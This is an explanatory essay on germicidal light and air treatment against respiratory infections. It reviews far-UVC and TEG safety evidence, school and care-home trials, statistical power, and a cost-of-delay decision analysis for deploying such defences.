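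Lerner and colleagues call the evidence for both TEG and far-UVC strong but still emerging. For now, they prefer upper-room lamps and portable air cleaners where people spend long days. That preference is reasonable for TEG, because the best long animal study is nearly 80 years old and the workers with the most exposure to glycols report symptoms.

### Known chemistry and unknown lifetime effects

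The wavelength of far-UVC light made its main by-product, ozone, predictable from the start, unlike the trihalomethanes in chlorinated water. If a monitor shows too much ozone, a building manager can dim the lamp or add a charcoal filter without waiting for anyone to fall ill.

Carter and colleagues note that many products of indoor ozone reactions have unknown toxicity, and that chemists identified some of them only in the past decade. Measuring a pollutant's concentration also doesn't establish its lifetime health effects. Carter and colleagues cite research linking even small increases in ozone to asthma attacks and deaths, but no one has followed children who spent years in classrooms where far-UVC lamps added a few parts per billion of ozone. The lamps could still be worthwhile if they prevented enough infections, but judging this requires estimates of both the infections prevented and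 the harm from the added pollution.

### Harms these designs could miss

The human studies are far too small to detect rare diseases. If the lamps caused serious eye disease in one person in 1,000 each year, the expected number of cases in the 36-month hospital study would be 0.012. Cancers may take decades to appear, so even a much larger three-year study might miss them. The mouse studies provide evidence about skin cancer, but less about slow damage to human eyes.

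People in the studies were also mostly healthy adults. Children, people recovering from eye surgery and people with open wounds could respond differently. Yamano and colleagues found no tumours in a few mice that had scratched and bitten one another during the experiment, but such a small test provides little evidence about chronic wounds in people. Cornea examinations and tests on healthy rats also would not detect a slight increase in asthma attacks caused by ozone or TEG.

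Researchers have mostly measured DNA dimers, skin redness and inflammation of the cornea. Udovicic and colleagues want studies of proteins in tears, which help protect the eye from infection, and of the microbes that normally live on skin and eyes. Far-UVC kills microbes and damages proteins, so it could plausibly affect either, and existing studies would probably have missed the effect.

The studies also don't reproduce the way people would encounter a widespread defence. The exposure limits cover eight hours, but someone could sit under lamps at work, on a train and in a restaurant on the same day. The same person might breathe ozone in one building and TEG in another. Most of the experiments used well-filtered lamps. An early experiment with an unfiltered lamp reddened the skin of two of its four volunteers, so cheap or badly made lamps could cause harm even if every result for good ones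 is correct.

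## Trials that count infections

A germicidal lamp can kill nearly all the virus in a room's air and still prevent few illnesses, because people also catch viruses by touch, at close range and in places without lamps. Most studies of germicidal light measure only its effect on microbes. Thornton, Fleck and colleagues (2022), in *The impact of heating, ventilation, and air conditioning design features*, found 32 studies of ultraviolet light and viruses relevant to ventilated buildings, but only five concerned people, all from the 1940s. Three groups have since reported trials in care homes, with results ranging from no clear effect to an implausibly large one.

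### One experiment, estimates from 36 to 14,800

Even the effect on microbes can be hard to determine. In the 2024 experiment *222 nm far-UVC light markedly reduces the level of infectious airborne virus*, Buonanno, Kleiman and colleagues tested far-UVC lamps in a mouse-cage cleaning room, where used bedding released a mouse norovirus that is harmless to people. They ran four ceiling lamps in alternate weeks over four months, collected 20 air samples and measured how much of the virus could still infect cells. The air contained 99.8 per cent less infectious virus with the lamps on (95 per cent interval 98.2 to 99.9), a 412-fold reduction.

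If fresh air mixed evenly through the room, the fans and lamps together cleared live virus 412 times as fast as the fans alone. The fans supplied 36 air changes an hour, so the lamps added 36 × 411, or about 14,800 equivalent air changes an hour (eACH).

But the air came in near the middle of the ceiling and left mainly through a door on one side, while the sampler stood on the other side. Buonanno and colleagues therefore thought that much of the fresh air never reached the sampler. They divided the ventilation rate by a mixing factor, which engineers typically set at 5 or 10 for a poorly mixed room.

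| Mixing factor | Effective ventilation per hour | eACH from the lamps (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (perfect mixing) | 36 | 14,800 (2,000–36,000) |
| 5 | 7.2 | 2,960 (400–7,200) |
| 10 | 3.6 | 1,480 (200–3,600) |

The figure of "at least 36" in Works in Progress is the room's ventilation rate, which the magazine seems to have mistaken for the effect of the lamps. The other three figures come from the same 412-fold fall. Buonanno and colleagues prefer the two lower ones, but they did not measure the mixing factor. When they released carbon dioxide into the empty room, it cleared at an average of 49 air changes an hour across six positions, including one beside the sampler. That is hard to reconcile with an effective rate of 3.6 or 7.2.

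A larger puzzle is why the lamps worked so well. The same team had measured the virus's sensitivity to far-UVC in a small laboratory chamber. That sensitivity implies that the average light level they modelled for the room, 0.82 microwatts per square centimetre, would add only about 7 equivalent air changes an hour. In a room that already had 36, this would remove 16 per cent of the virus, but the lamps removed 99.8 per cent. Buonanno and colleagues suggest that particles in turbulent air may be easier to inactivate than those in the chamber's smooth flow, and they call for more research.

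The difference between the higher estimates may hardly matter for preventing illness. In a room with 2 air changes an hour, a lamp that adds the equivalent of 184 more leaves about 1 per cent of the virus, and one that adds 1,480 leaves about 0.1 per cent. If people catch half their infections elsewhere, neither lamp can prevent those.

### Measles on the school bus

In 1937 researchers put upper-room lamps in classrooms at the Germantown Friends School in Philadelphia. During a record measles epidemic in the study's fourth year, 14.5 per cent of susceptible children in the treated classrooms fell ill, compared with 55 per cent in the others. The New Republic's *In 1941 We Thought We Could Eradicate Airborne Diseases* describes the epidemic as stopping among the younger children while it raged in the older classes. The two groups therefore differed in age as well as treatment, and older children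 may have had different contacts outside school. Still, the gap is large, and a large effect is plausible because measles spreads so readily through air.

New York's health department tried to repeat the result in rural schools in 1945–46. At Port Byron, 90.4 per cent of susceptible children in classrooms with lamps caught measles, compared with 83 per cent in classrooms without them. Many of the children rode to school on buses, which had no lamps. Among those who did not ride the bus, the figures were 69.2 per cent with lamps and 77.4 per cent without.

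The bus explanation is reasonable, but the investigators found it only after the main comparison had disappointed them, and a gap of 8 percentage points in part of one school could be chance. The intensity of the epidemic would also have hidden some of the benefit, because a child can catch measles only once and removing one of several exposures often doesn't prevent infection. If the chance of escaping infection falls exponentially with exposure, the fall from 77.4 to 69.2 per cent corresponds to about a fifth less exposure, though only a tenth fewer cases.

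*Airborne spread of measles in a suburban elementary school* (1978) analyses a later outbreak, in 1974, in which one girl infected 28 other children in 14 classrooms, although 97 per cent of the pupils had been vaccinated. Its model divides each child's risk among the home classroom, air that the ventilation system recirculated, and the school bus. In such a building, a lamp in one classroom could also protect children in other rooms, and the pupils in that classroom could still catch measles from children in other classes.

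Statisticians call this contamination between groups, and it makes the groups look more alike than they would if separate. Some early researchers tried to avoid it by treating larger units. Downes's *The Control of Acute Respiratory Illness by Ultra Violet Lights* describes a study in Westchester County, New York, that aimed to treat the air shared by the children of one town, Pleasantville, and used nearby Mount Kisco for comparison. This design reduces contamination but has the weakness of leaving only two units to compare, as in the Grand Rapids fluoridation trial.

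Ryan (2023), in *Decreased Respiratory-Related Absenteeism among Preschool Students*, reviewed the early school trials and found slightly more encouraging results where researchers put lamps throughout entire buildings. In New Haven, researchers put lamps in only some classrooms at eight schools and saw no effect on absence over four and a half months.

Ryan also analysed attendance at a preschool that installed lamps in every classroom in December 1945. Afterwards, absence from respiratory illness was a third to a half lower in all but the hottest months. The records cover nine years, much longer than any of the trials. But there was no comparison school, and the figures came from a document, probably by the lamp maker Westinghouse, that another manufacturer found in its own archive. A company has more reason to keep favourable results than unfavourable ones. Absence was also low during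 the influenza epidemic of 1946–47, which is some evidence for the lamps because a run of healthy winters can't explain it.

The trials of triethylene glycol (TEG) in hospital wards in the 1940s were inconclusive too. The researchers struggled to keep the vapour at a steady concentration, so a disappointing result could mean either that TEG did not prevent infections or that the air in the wards often contained too little of it. No modern trial has counted infections in rooms treated with TEG, so the case for its effectiveness depends on chamber tests and these old studies.

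### Lamps and filters in care homes

Care homes suit this kind of research because residents spend most of their time in one building and fall ill often. Shoubridge, Brass and colleagues (2025) tested conventional germicidal lamps in South Australia (*Germicidal UV Light and Incidence of Acute Respiratory Infection in Long-Term Care*). Hay, Brierley and colleagues (2026) tested portable filters in England (*High-Efficiency Particulate Air Filters to Prevent Winter Respiratory Infections in Care Homes*). Kristensen, Mogensen and colleagues (2026) tested far-UVC in Denmark (*The potential effectiveness of far-UVC (222 nm) in preventing infections*). The table gives each result as a rate ratio, the infection rate with treatment divided by the rate without it, so 1 means no effect.

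| Trial | Treated spaces | Infections counted | Rate ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoubridge and colleagues | Communal areas, 4 homes | 227 with lamps on, 248 with lamps off | 0.91 (0.77–1.09) |
| Hay and colleagues | Communal rooms and bedrooms, 91 homes in the trial | 390 with filters, 442 without | 0.92 (0.64–1.33) |
| Kristensen and colleagues | Common rooms, 1 home | 12, against 600 in 10 untreated homes | 0.12 (0.04–0.34) |
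| Kristensen and colleagues | Common rooms and bedrooms, 1 home | 78, against the same 600 | 0.69 (0.23–2.07) |

In the Australian trial, each home had two matching zones. Staff ran the lamps in one zone for six weeks, switched them off for two, and then ran them in the other zone. Over 110 weeks the homes recorded 596 respiratory infections. The comparison excluded the 121 that occurred during the two-week breaks. If chance alone had divided the other 475 between two equal groups, a difference of 21 or more would have occurred about one time in three.

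Shoubridge and colleagues then ran an analysis they had not planned, fitting a trend to the running total of infections in each group. The total rose by 2.61 a week without the lamps and 2.29 with them, a difference of 12.2 per cent that was statistically significant in their model (p = 0.004). They conclude that the lamps did reduce the total number of infections. SAHMRI, the institute that led the trial, reports a 12 per cent reduction in its announcement, *Spotlight on technology to protect older Australians from respiratory infections*.

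The planned result deserves more weight. The two analyses agree fairly well about the size of the effect, at 9 and 12 per cent, and differ mainly in how certain it appears. Running totals can make a result look more certain than it is because each week's figure includes all the earlier ones, so a single early outbreak shifts every later point. The researchers adjusted for this, but they still had only 475 infections to analyse. Even the planned analysis may overstate the certainty, because its interval is about as wide as it would be if every infection were independent, and infections in a care home come in outbreaks.

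The trial could also have underestimated the lamps' effect. The researchers treated corridors, lobbies and dining rooms but no bedrooms, and residents and staff moved freely between zones. People from the treated zone could catch a virus in the untreated one, and people from the untreated zone could benefit from having fewer ill neighbours. Both would push the rate ratio towards 1. The effect of treating a whole building may therefore be larger than 9 per cent, but the trial can't show how much larger, or even that the lamps have any effect.

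Hay and colleagues largely avoided this problem by randomly assigning whole homes. Their trial recorded more infections than the Australian one but produced a wider interval, because it compared different homes, while the Australian trial compared each zone with itself. The result is compatible with filters reducing or increasing infections by a third. They designed the trial to detect a halving of infections, and they acknowledge that it could have missed a worthwhile reduction of 25 per cent.

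Air scientists interviewed in CIDRAP's *Can air purifiers prevent flu and COVID-19 in nursing homes?* objected that the filters were too weak. Joseph Allen of Harvard and Linsey Marr of Virginia Tech each estimated that the filters provided one or two air changes an hour, while the CDC recommends five. The trial's figures support this estimate. A bedroom filter on its quietest setting delivered 60 cubic metres of clean air an hour, which is 1.7 air changes an hour in a room of 15 square metres with a 2.4-metre ceiling.

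Allen and Marr also suspected that many filters were switched off, but this is less convincing. Marr relied on the paper's phrase "low intervention adherence", which appears only in a list of possible explanations. According to the next sentence, staff usually kept the filters on. The typical bedroom filter was in use on 97 per cent of days, although the researchers never visited to check, and some residents tampered with the machines. Hay and colleagues doubt that homes would have accepted more filters or louder ones. Their trial is therefore fairly good evidence about the level of filtration care homes will tolerate, but poor evidence about the effect of much cleaner air.

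### The Danish far-UVC trial

Kristensen and colleagues report far better results, but on much weaker evidence. They did not assign the 12 homes at random, and only one home had each arrangement of lamps, so nobody can separate the lamps' effect from anything else peculiar to that home, such as a winter without an outbreak or a doctor who seldom sends residents to hospital. The home with the rate ratio of 0.12 also cleaned its common rooms every day, which only a tenth of the untreated homes did. The researchers adjusted for residents' ages but not for cleaning.

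The reduction was 31 per cent in the home with 96 lamps, including one in each of 72 bedrooms, and 88 per cent in the home with 30. Light levels in the two homes' common rooms were similar, so if the lamps caused the 88 per cent reduction, adding lamps in bedrooms should not have made the effect smaller.

The choice of outcome is another reason to doubt the result. The researchers counted infections treated in hospital, including urinary tract infections, which often come from bacteria that a person already carries. Even if the lamps stopped every airborne infection, they would be unlikely to reduce this total by 88 per cent. For respiratory infections alone, the rate ratios were 0.18 and 0.70. When the researchers combined the two treated homes, the rate ratio for all infections was 0.40, with an interval from 0.15 to 1.1, which includes 1, the value for no effect.

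One author is affiliated with UV Medico, which made the lamps, and the team registered the trial publicly about a year after it ended. Kristensen and colleagues acknowledge most of these problems. They write that the pattern suggests unmeasured bias or chance, and they present the trial as a reason to run a randomised one. Their trial did show that a care home can run far-UVC lamps for six months at doses designed to stay within the stricter exposure limit, although staff found a few lamps unplugged.

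### Two blinded trials still to report

The French trial RESPROTECT should be harder to dispute. *Efficacy of ultraviolet germicidal irradiation (UVGI) devices to decrease the incidence* (Cornille, Luneau and colleagues, 2026) describes 848 upper-room devices in the communal areas of 12 nursing homes. Half the homes had working lamps in the first winter and the other half in the second. In the homes without working lamps, installers fitted hidden filters that blocked the ultraviolet light, so neither staff nor residents could tell the difference. The trial counts respiratory infections that lead to oxygen treatment, hospital or death, which staff are less likely to overlook than a cough. The researchers are also sampling the air for viruses, which Shoubridge and colleagues had planned but could not do under pandemic restrictions. If infections don't fall, the samples may show whether the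 lamps failed to clear the air or people caught their infections in other ways.

Follow-up ended on 30 April 2026. Veeva's *Impact of airborne pathogen inactivation devices using UVGI against respiratory diseases*, a copy of the trial's registry entry, listed results as due by the middle of the year, but the team does not appear to have published any by early December. Cornille and colleagues calculated that 12 homes would give them an 80 per cent chance of detecting a halving of infections. If the real effect is close to the Australian estimate of 9 per cent, they will probably report no significant difference even though the lamps prevented some infections.

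Kristensen and colleagues knew of only one randomised trial of far-UVC under way in care homes. *Preventing Respiratory Viral Illness Invisibly (PRiVII)* is the published protocol for that trial, which is in Nova Scotia, Canada. According to Veeva's *Far-UVC Light Devices in Long-term Care Facilities to Reduce Infections*, the researchers divided three facilities into "neighbourhoods" of 18 to 36 residents. They randomly chose which neighbourhoods would have 222-nanometre lamps in their common areas and which would have identical-looking lamps without far-UVC. Research Nova Scotia (2023), which funds the trial, added $1.1 million to extend it with newer lamps. This trial has no public results yet either. The dummy lamps should prevent biased reporting, but the neighbourhoods share buildings, so infections could pass between treated and untreated groups, as they could in the Australian trial.

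Other trials have failed for practical reasons. Works in Progress describes a study of tuberculosis in homeless shelters that ended with too few cases because the disease was declining nationally. In another trial, hospitals stopped routine influenza testing partway through. In a classroom study, some teachers switched off noisy filters and some schools never installed their lamps, which removed much of the difference between the groups being compared.

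### Why a few treated rooms reveal so little

Suppose a town's children catch a fifth of their respiratory infections in classrooms, and lamps prevent 70 per cent of the infections that would occur in any treated room. Lamps in the classrooms would then reduce the children's infections by 14 per cent. If the town treated enough buses, shops, halls and workplaces to cover 80 per cent of infections, the reduction would be 56 per cent, before counting any infections the children no longer passed on.

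A trial with two groups of equal size needs a total of about 31.4 ÷ (ln r)² infections to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rate ratio r, where ln is the natural logarithm. That is about 1,400 infections for a 14 per cent reduction (r = 0.86) and about 50 for a 56 per cent reduction (r = 0.44).

Both numbers are too low because infections come in clusters. If people live or study in groups of 40 and the correlation within each group is 0.1, the value that Cornille and colleagues assumed, the totals must be 4.9 times as large (1 + 39 × 0.1). The classroom trial would then need about 6,800 infections and the town-wide trial about 230. If each person has one infection per winter, the classroom trial would need roughly 7,000 people and the town-wide trial a few hundred.

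By the same formula, the trial by Shoubridge and colleagues, with 475 infections, could reliably detect only reductions of about 23 per cent or more. This calculation ignores clustering, which would raise the threshold. Reliably detecting a 9 per cent reduction would take about 3,500 infections.

The town-wide trial needs fewer people but is much harder to organise. It compares whole towns, so a single treated town would have the same weakness as the single treated homes in Denmark. Researchers would need several treated and several untreated towns, with equipment in most of the shared rooms of each treated town.

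A very large classroom trial could measure the 14 per cent precisely and still leave the 56 per cent unknown, because nobody knows what share of infections people catch in each kind of room, or how many they catch through the air at all. Hay and colleagues knew of no data on how much each route of transmission contributes. Treating most shared air would also protect people indirectly, since everyone who avoids infection avoids passing it on. Pupils in a single treated school would get little of this indirect protection while the epidemic continued around them.

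A standard formula shows roughly how large the indirect effect could be. If each case would infect R others in a population where nobody is immune and everyone mixes at random, the share z of people who eventually catch the disease satisfies z = 1 − e^(−Rz). The table gives the results when transmission falls by 14 or 56 per cent across a whole population.

| R without treatment | Infected, no treatment | Infected, transmission down 14% | Infected, transmission down 56% |
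|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 42% | 20% | Almost none |
| 3 | 94% | 90% | 44% |
| 6 | 99.7% | 99.4% | 91% |

A 14 per cent reduction in transmission halves the size of an epidemic if the virus is mildly contagious. If it is very contagious, most people still get infected even with the 56 per cent reduction, unless they also take other precautions. But the epidemic would grow more slowly, which could give a country time to distribute masks or vaccines.

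### What no trial can show about an engineered pathogen

No ethical trial could expose people to an engineered pandemic virus, so evidence about such a virus has to come from ordinary infections and laboratory tests. The table shows one reason to be cautious about evidence from ordinary infections, which is that the same lamps could stop a winter virus but barely slow a pandemic, because most people have some immunity to common viruses and might have none to a new one.

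The pathogen might also respond differently to the treatment. In Buonanno and colleagues' test chamber, inactivating 90 per cent of the mouse norovirus took about nine times as much far-UVC as it did for an influenza virus. Someone designing a weapon could choose a hardy virus, or release so much of it that enough would survive to infect people. If the pathogen spread largely by touch or at very close range, treating the air would help less than it does against measles.

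A trial in a normal winter also can't measure how changes in people's behavior would affect the lamps' benefit in a deadly epidemic. People would stay at home, so more infections would happen in households, where there may be no lamps. Essential workers would still share air at work, so the benefit might be concentrated among them.

Researchers have tried to study transmission directly by having infected volunteers share rooms with healthy ones, but Works in Progress reports that these experiments were too small to produce enough infections. Chamber tests can measure how light or vapour affects a range of viruses, including relatives of likely weapons. Field trials could add to these results by identifying which virus caused each illness. If treating the air reduced infections with several viruses that differ in hardiness and in how they spread, it would be more likely to work against an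 unfamiliar one. Shoubridge and colleagues could not make that comparison because overstretched laboratories tested some of their samples only for the virus that causes COVID-19.

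## Weighing the cost of delay against unforeseen harm

A government deciding whether to put germicidal lamps in schools could mistakenly deploy something that turns out to harm people, or withhold something that would have saved lives. The harm from withholding is harder to see. A doctor can examine a child whose eyes a lamp has injured, but nobody can identify the children who caught influenza because their classroom had no lamp. Officials who fear blame therefore have a reason to wait, regardless of how many people each mistake would hurt.

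### Evidence in proportion to the stakes

In *The Environment and Disease*, the British statistician Austin Bradford Hill (1965) listed nine things to consider before concluding that an exposure causes a disease, and then discussed when to act. He thought scientists should judge whether a cause is real without regard to the consequences, but that a decision to act almost inevitably involves "differential standards before we convict".

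For example, Hill thought slight evidence might be enough to restrict a drug for morning sickness, because little harm would follow if the suspicion was wrong. Fair evidence might justify replacing an industrial oil that probably causes cancer. But he would want very strong evidence before making people burn a fuel they disliked at home, or give up cigarettes and fatty food.

Treating shared air is most like Hill's household fuel example, because it imposes a change on people where they live and work. His reasoning also applies to evidence of harm once lamps are running. Slight evidence that they irritate people's eyes would justify dimming them, because little would be lost. Removing every lamp during a pandemic would require much stronger evidence.

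In *The missed lessons of Sir Austin Bradford Hill*, Phillips and Goodman (2004) complain that researchers turned Hill's list of considerations for judging causation into a checklist and ignored his point about costs and benefits. They add that keeping things as they are is also a decision. They think his example of a morning-sickness drug was a poor one because he dismissed the interests of the women taking it. One such drug, Bendectin, later left the market and then regained its reputation, so a precaution that seemed harmless had a downside.

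Hill also warned that "far too often we deduce 'no difference' from 'no significant difference'". This warning applies to both the small eye-safety studies and the care-home trials.

### A price for each kind of error

Hill offered no method for calculating how much evidence is enough. *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (Montazerhodjat and Lo, 2015) proposed one for drugs. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally expects a trial to have at most a 2.5 per cent chance of making a useless drug look effective. The paper calculated which threshold would do patients the least harm overall, counting the harm from both approving useless drugs and rejecting effective ones.

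They measured both harms on a scale from 0 (no loss of health) to 1 (death), using American data for 2010. To calculate a disease's severity, they added its deaths to the years people lived with disability because of it, then divided the total by the number of patients and deaths. The same calculation for injuries from medical treatment gave 0.07, which they used as the harm of taking a useless drug. They assumed that each drug had an even chance of working before its trial.

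Suppose that after the trial a drug has a probability q of working. The expected loss per patient is (1 − q) × 0.07 if the drug is approved and q × severity if it is rejected. Approval is therefore better when q exceeds 0.07 ÷ (0.07 + severity). The last column of the table applies this rule to their figures.

| Disease | Severity | Best trial size, people per group | Best chance of approving a useless drug | Approve if the probability of working exceeds |
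|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 1,027 | 27.9% | 9% |
| Influenza | 0.20 | 1,744 | 6.0% | 26% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 2,414 | 1.2% | 58% |

People with pancreatic cancer have so little to lose that a drug with a one-in-ten chance of working is worth approving. Prostate cancer is much less severe, so a drug for it should be more likely than not to work. The usual 2.5 per cent limit on the chance that an ineffective drug passes its trial is therefore too strict for some diseases and too lax for others. *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) recommends a limit of 23.9 to 27.8 per cent for pancreatic cancer and 1.2 to 1.5 per cent for prostate cancer.

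The method also includes the harm caused by delay. If the drug works, each extra person per group postpones its approval, which is assumed to do 0.004 per cent as much harm as never approving it. Adding a thousand people per group would therefore do 4 per cent as much harm. This is one reason the best trial for pancreatic cancer is less than half the size of the one for prostate cancer.

Delay does more harm during an epidemic because the disease is spreading. In *Bayesian Adaptive Clinical Trials for Anti‐Infective Therapeutics during Epidemic Outbreaks*, Chaudhuri, Lo and colleagues (2020) calculated an optimal significance threshold of 7.1 per cent for trials of a COVID-19 treatment and 13.6 per cent for a vaccine, assuming that each infected person infects two others. If that number instead falls from 3 to 1.5 over time, the thresholds rise to 14.4 and 26.4 per cent.

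Regulators have begun to take up the idea. The FDA's draft guidance *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (January 2026) describes choosing a trial's success criteria to minimise the expected loss from approving ineffective drugs and rejecting effective ones. The draft is not binding, and a false-positive rate of 2.5 per cent remains the usual standard.

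None of these thresholds applies directly to lamps or vapour. In Montazerhodjat and Lo's model, the harm from side effects is known and only the drug's effectiveness is uncertain. Much of the uncertainty about treated air concerns its long-term side effects, and most of the people exposed are healthy. But both decisions depend on how probable a benefit must be before acting is better than holding back.

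### What a year's delay costs

A simple formula gives the number of deaths to expect from waiting a year:

**delay cost = p × L × r + B**

Here p is the chance of a catastrophic outbreak that year, L is the number of people it would kill without the defence, r is the share of those deaths the defence would prevent, and B is the number of deaths from ordinary infections the defence would prevent in a year. Forecasts of human-caused epidemics are the main guide to p. The value of r depends on how much treating the air reduces infection, which trials have not yet settled.

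The figures for p and L must describe the same event. Forecasters' estimates of roughly 0.1 to 1.5 per cent a year are for outbreaks that kill at least 100,000 people worldwide. Multiplying these estimates by the death toll of the worst imaginable attack would greatly exaggerate the cost of delay.

### What a study could detect

Waiting for a safety study saves lives only if the study detects a hazard and someone then acts on the result. A study that finds no hazard may have been too small to detect one. Researchers who see no cases of a harm among n people can be 95 per cent confident only that the risk per person is below about 3/n, because at that risk the chance that all n people escape harm, (1 − 3/n)ⁿ, is about 5 per cent.

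When an event has not occurred in n cases, statisticians use the rule of three to put the upper limit of its risk at about 3/n, with 95 per cent confidence. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons reporting complication rates of zero, and noted that it works for groups of more than 30. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without a complication may still have a 3 per cent risk of one.

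Drug regulators accept that trials can miss serious harms. FDA's *The Extent of Population Exposure to Assess Clinical Safety* (1995), a guideline for drugs that people take for years, calls for companies to treat about 1,500 people in all, 300 to 600 of them for six months and 100 for a year. It notes that even if none of those 100 people is seriously harmed, the yearly risk could still be 3 per cent. It also does not expect trials to characterise harms that affect fewer than one patient in 1,000. If everyone in a country of 300 million were exposed, a harm at that threshold would affect 300,000 people.

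Under the guideline, larger or longer studies of a drug may be necessary if there is reason to suspect late harm, healthy people will take it to prevent disease, or the evidence of benefit is indirect. All three conditions apply to treating air with ultraviolet light. Other kinds of ultraviolet light cause skin cancer, most of the people exposed would be healthy, and the best evidence of benefit is a fall in airborne microbes.

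A hazard that killed 3,000 people a year in a country of 300 million would kill one in 100,000 annually. By the rule of three, ruling it out would take 300,000 people exposed for a year with no deaths. That number would be enough only if the lamps caused a disease that nobody otherwise gets. If they instead added one death per 100,000 people a year to a disease that already killed 33 per 100,000, a study comparing equal groups of exposed and unexposed people would need more than 100 million person-years in total to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the increase.

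A larger study doesn't help detect harms that take longer to appear than the study lasts. If a quarter of the plausible hazards appeared within five years, a five-year study large enough to detect 80 per cent of those would catch a fifth of all plausible hazards.

Treating the upper limit of 3/n as the actual risk would be a mistake. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using this limit in further calculations to be conservative can backfire. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that the pessimism compounds when people combine several risks. Suppose 300 people use a lamp and none develops any of four possible conditions. The upper limit for each condition is 1 per cent, and adding the four limits gives 4 per cent. But the upper limit for developing at least one of the conditions is also 1 per cent, because none of the 300 people did.

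A best estimate of the risk requires some judgement about how likely the harm seemed before the study, which statisticians call a prior. Standard priors meant to express complete ignorance can give different estimates. If a study of 100 people finds no cases, one common prior gives an expected risk of about 1 per cent and another gives half that. Both are far too high for a fatal disease caused by a dim lamp whose light barely penetrates the skin. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* therefore recommends using everything already known, and being "candid" instead of conservative.

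### An illustrative calculation

The following illustrative figures describe a country of 300 million people that could deploy a defence now or study it for five years first. In the hopeful case, the defence prevents a fifth of deaths in a catastrophic outbreak and 4,000 deaths a year from ordinary infections. In the doubtful case, a catastrophe is less likely and the defence hardly works.

| | Hopeful case | Doubtful case |
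|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of catastrophe (p) | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| Deaths without the defence (L) | 10 million | 10 million |
| Share prevented (r) | 20% | 2% |
| Ordinary deaths prevented a year (B) | 4,000 | 0 |
| Cost of one year's delay | 6,000 deaths | 20 deaths |
| Cost of five years' delay | 30,000 deaths | 100 deaths |

Now suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the defence has an unknown hazard that would kill 3,000 people a year for 30 years before anyone discovered it. That would be 90,000 deaths if the hazard was real, so the expected number is 9,000. A study that catches a fifth of such hazards would save 1,800 lives on average. In the hopeful case, waiting for the study would lead to 30,000 other deaths, so deploying without it is better. In the doubtful case, waiting would lead to only 100 other deaths, so waiting is better.

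The doubtful case is an argument against deploying at all, because deployment would be expected to cause 300 deaths a year and prevent 20. If the study found nothing, the probability of a hazard would fall only from 10 to 8.2 per cent. The expected harm would still be about 245 deaths a year, so a clean result from such a weak study would not justify deployment.

In the hopeful case, 1,800 is a generous estimate of the benefit of waiting. A defence that prevents 6,000 deaths a year and causes 3,000 saves lives overall, so a government that counted only deaths would keep using it even after the study found the hazard. The discovery would help only if it led to a way to remove the hazard and keep the benefit, such as a better filter on the lamp. Cities did this with the by-products of chlorination.

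A calculation like this can depend heavily on one doubtful figure, so the next table starts from the hopeful case and changes one input at a time.

| Change to the hopeful case | Deaths from five years' delay | Deaths the study avoids |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30,000 | 1,800 |
| Chance of catastrophe 0.01% | 21,000 | 1,800 |
| Chance of catastrophe 1.5% | 170,000 | 1,800 |
| Catastrophe kills 100,000 | 20,100 | 1,800 |
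| Defence prevents 2% of catastrophe deaths | 21,000 | 1,800 |
| No ordinary deaths prevented | 10,000 | 1,800 |
| Hazard 50% likely | 30,000 | 9,000 |
| Hazard kills 30,000 a year | 30,000 | 18,000 |
| Study catches every hazard | 30,000 | 9,000 |

No single change makes waiting the better choice, but two together can. If the defence prevents no ordinary deaths and only 2 per cent of deaths in a catastrophe, a five-year delay leads to 1,000 deaths, fewer than the study prevents, with the chance of catastrophe unchanged at 0.1 per cent. Both changes concern whether the defence works, so a government unsure whether to wait would learn more from good infection trials than from better forecasts of bioterrorism.

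In the hopeful case, ordinary infections account for two thirds of the deaths that delay would cause. The figure of 4,000 deaths a year would be right if these infections killed 40,000 people a year and the defence prevented a tenth of those deaths, but no trial has shown that it reduces deaths.

Both cases also leave out natural pandemics, which simulations suggest kill an average of 2.5 million people a year worldwide. A country of 300 million has a little under 4 per cent of the world's population, so its proportional share of these deaths would be about 90,000 a year. Preventing just 2 per cent of them would save 1,800 people a year, or 9,000 over five years, which would reverse the result in the doubtful case. But a rich country might suffer less than its proportional share, and the share of deaths prevented could be well below 2 per cent if the virus were very contagious.

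### Adding money

Lamps cost money that could save lives in other ways. Suppose, again for illustration, that the country has 10 billion square feet of shared indoor space, that lamps last five years, and that the government will pay up to $10 million to prevent a death. Works in Progress quotes a price of $2,500 for a lamp that covers 1,000 square feet. At that price, equipping the whole space would cost $25 billion, or $5 billion a year. That is about $830,000 per death prevented in the hopeful case, well below the government's limit, and $250 million in the doubtful case, far above it.

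At Lerner and colleagues' lower estimate of $10,000 a year for the same area, the lamps would cost $100 billion a year. Even in the hopeful case, each death prevented would cost about $17 million. At that price, the government should not buy the lamps even if it knew they were perfectly safe.

Waiting may also make the equipment cheaper. If the price of a lamp fell from $2,500 to $600 in five years, the country would save $19 billion, as much as it would pay to prevent 1,900 deaths. That is much less than the value of preventing the 30,000 deaths that delay would cause in the hopeful case, but 19 times the value of preventing the 100 deaths in the doubtful one. A $100 million safety study would justify its cost by preventing ten deaths, so it is worth doing whether or not deployment waits for the result.

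### The value of keeping options open

Economists have a more formal argument for waiting. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered development that would permanently destroy a natural area whose future value was unknown. They found that the chance to learn more strengthens the case for postponing an irreversible step. Claude Henry reached a similar conclusion the same year.

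For example, suppose a dam would bring benefits worth 60 but flood a valley worth either 20 or 80, with equal probability, and that in a year everyone will know which. On average the valley is worth 50, so building now brings an expected gain of 10. A government that waits will build only if the valley turns out to be worth 20, which gives an even chance of gaining 40, or 20 on average. Waiting is worth 10 more than building now, minus the loss from a year without the dam.

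The OECD calls this extra amount quasi-option value, the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It exists only if the outcome is uncertain, the commitment is irreversible and there is a chance to learn. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) relates it to a similar idea in the theory of business investment, where a company may do better to postpone even a project it expects to be profitable.

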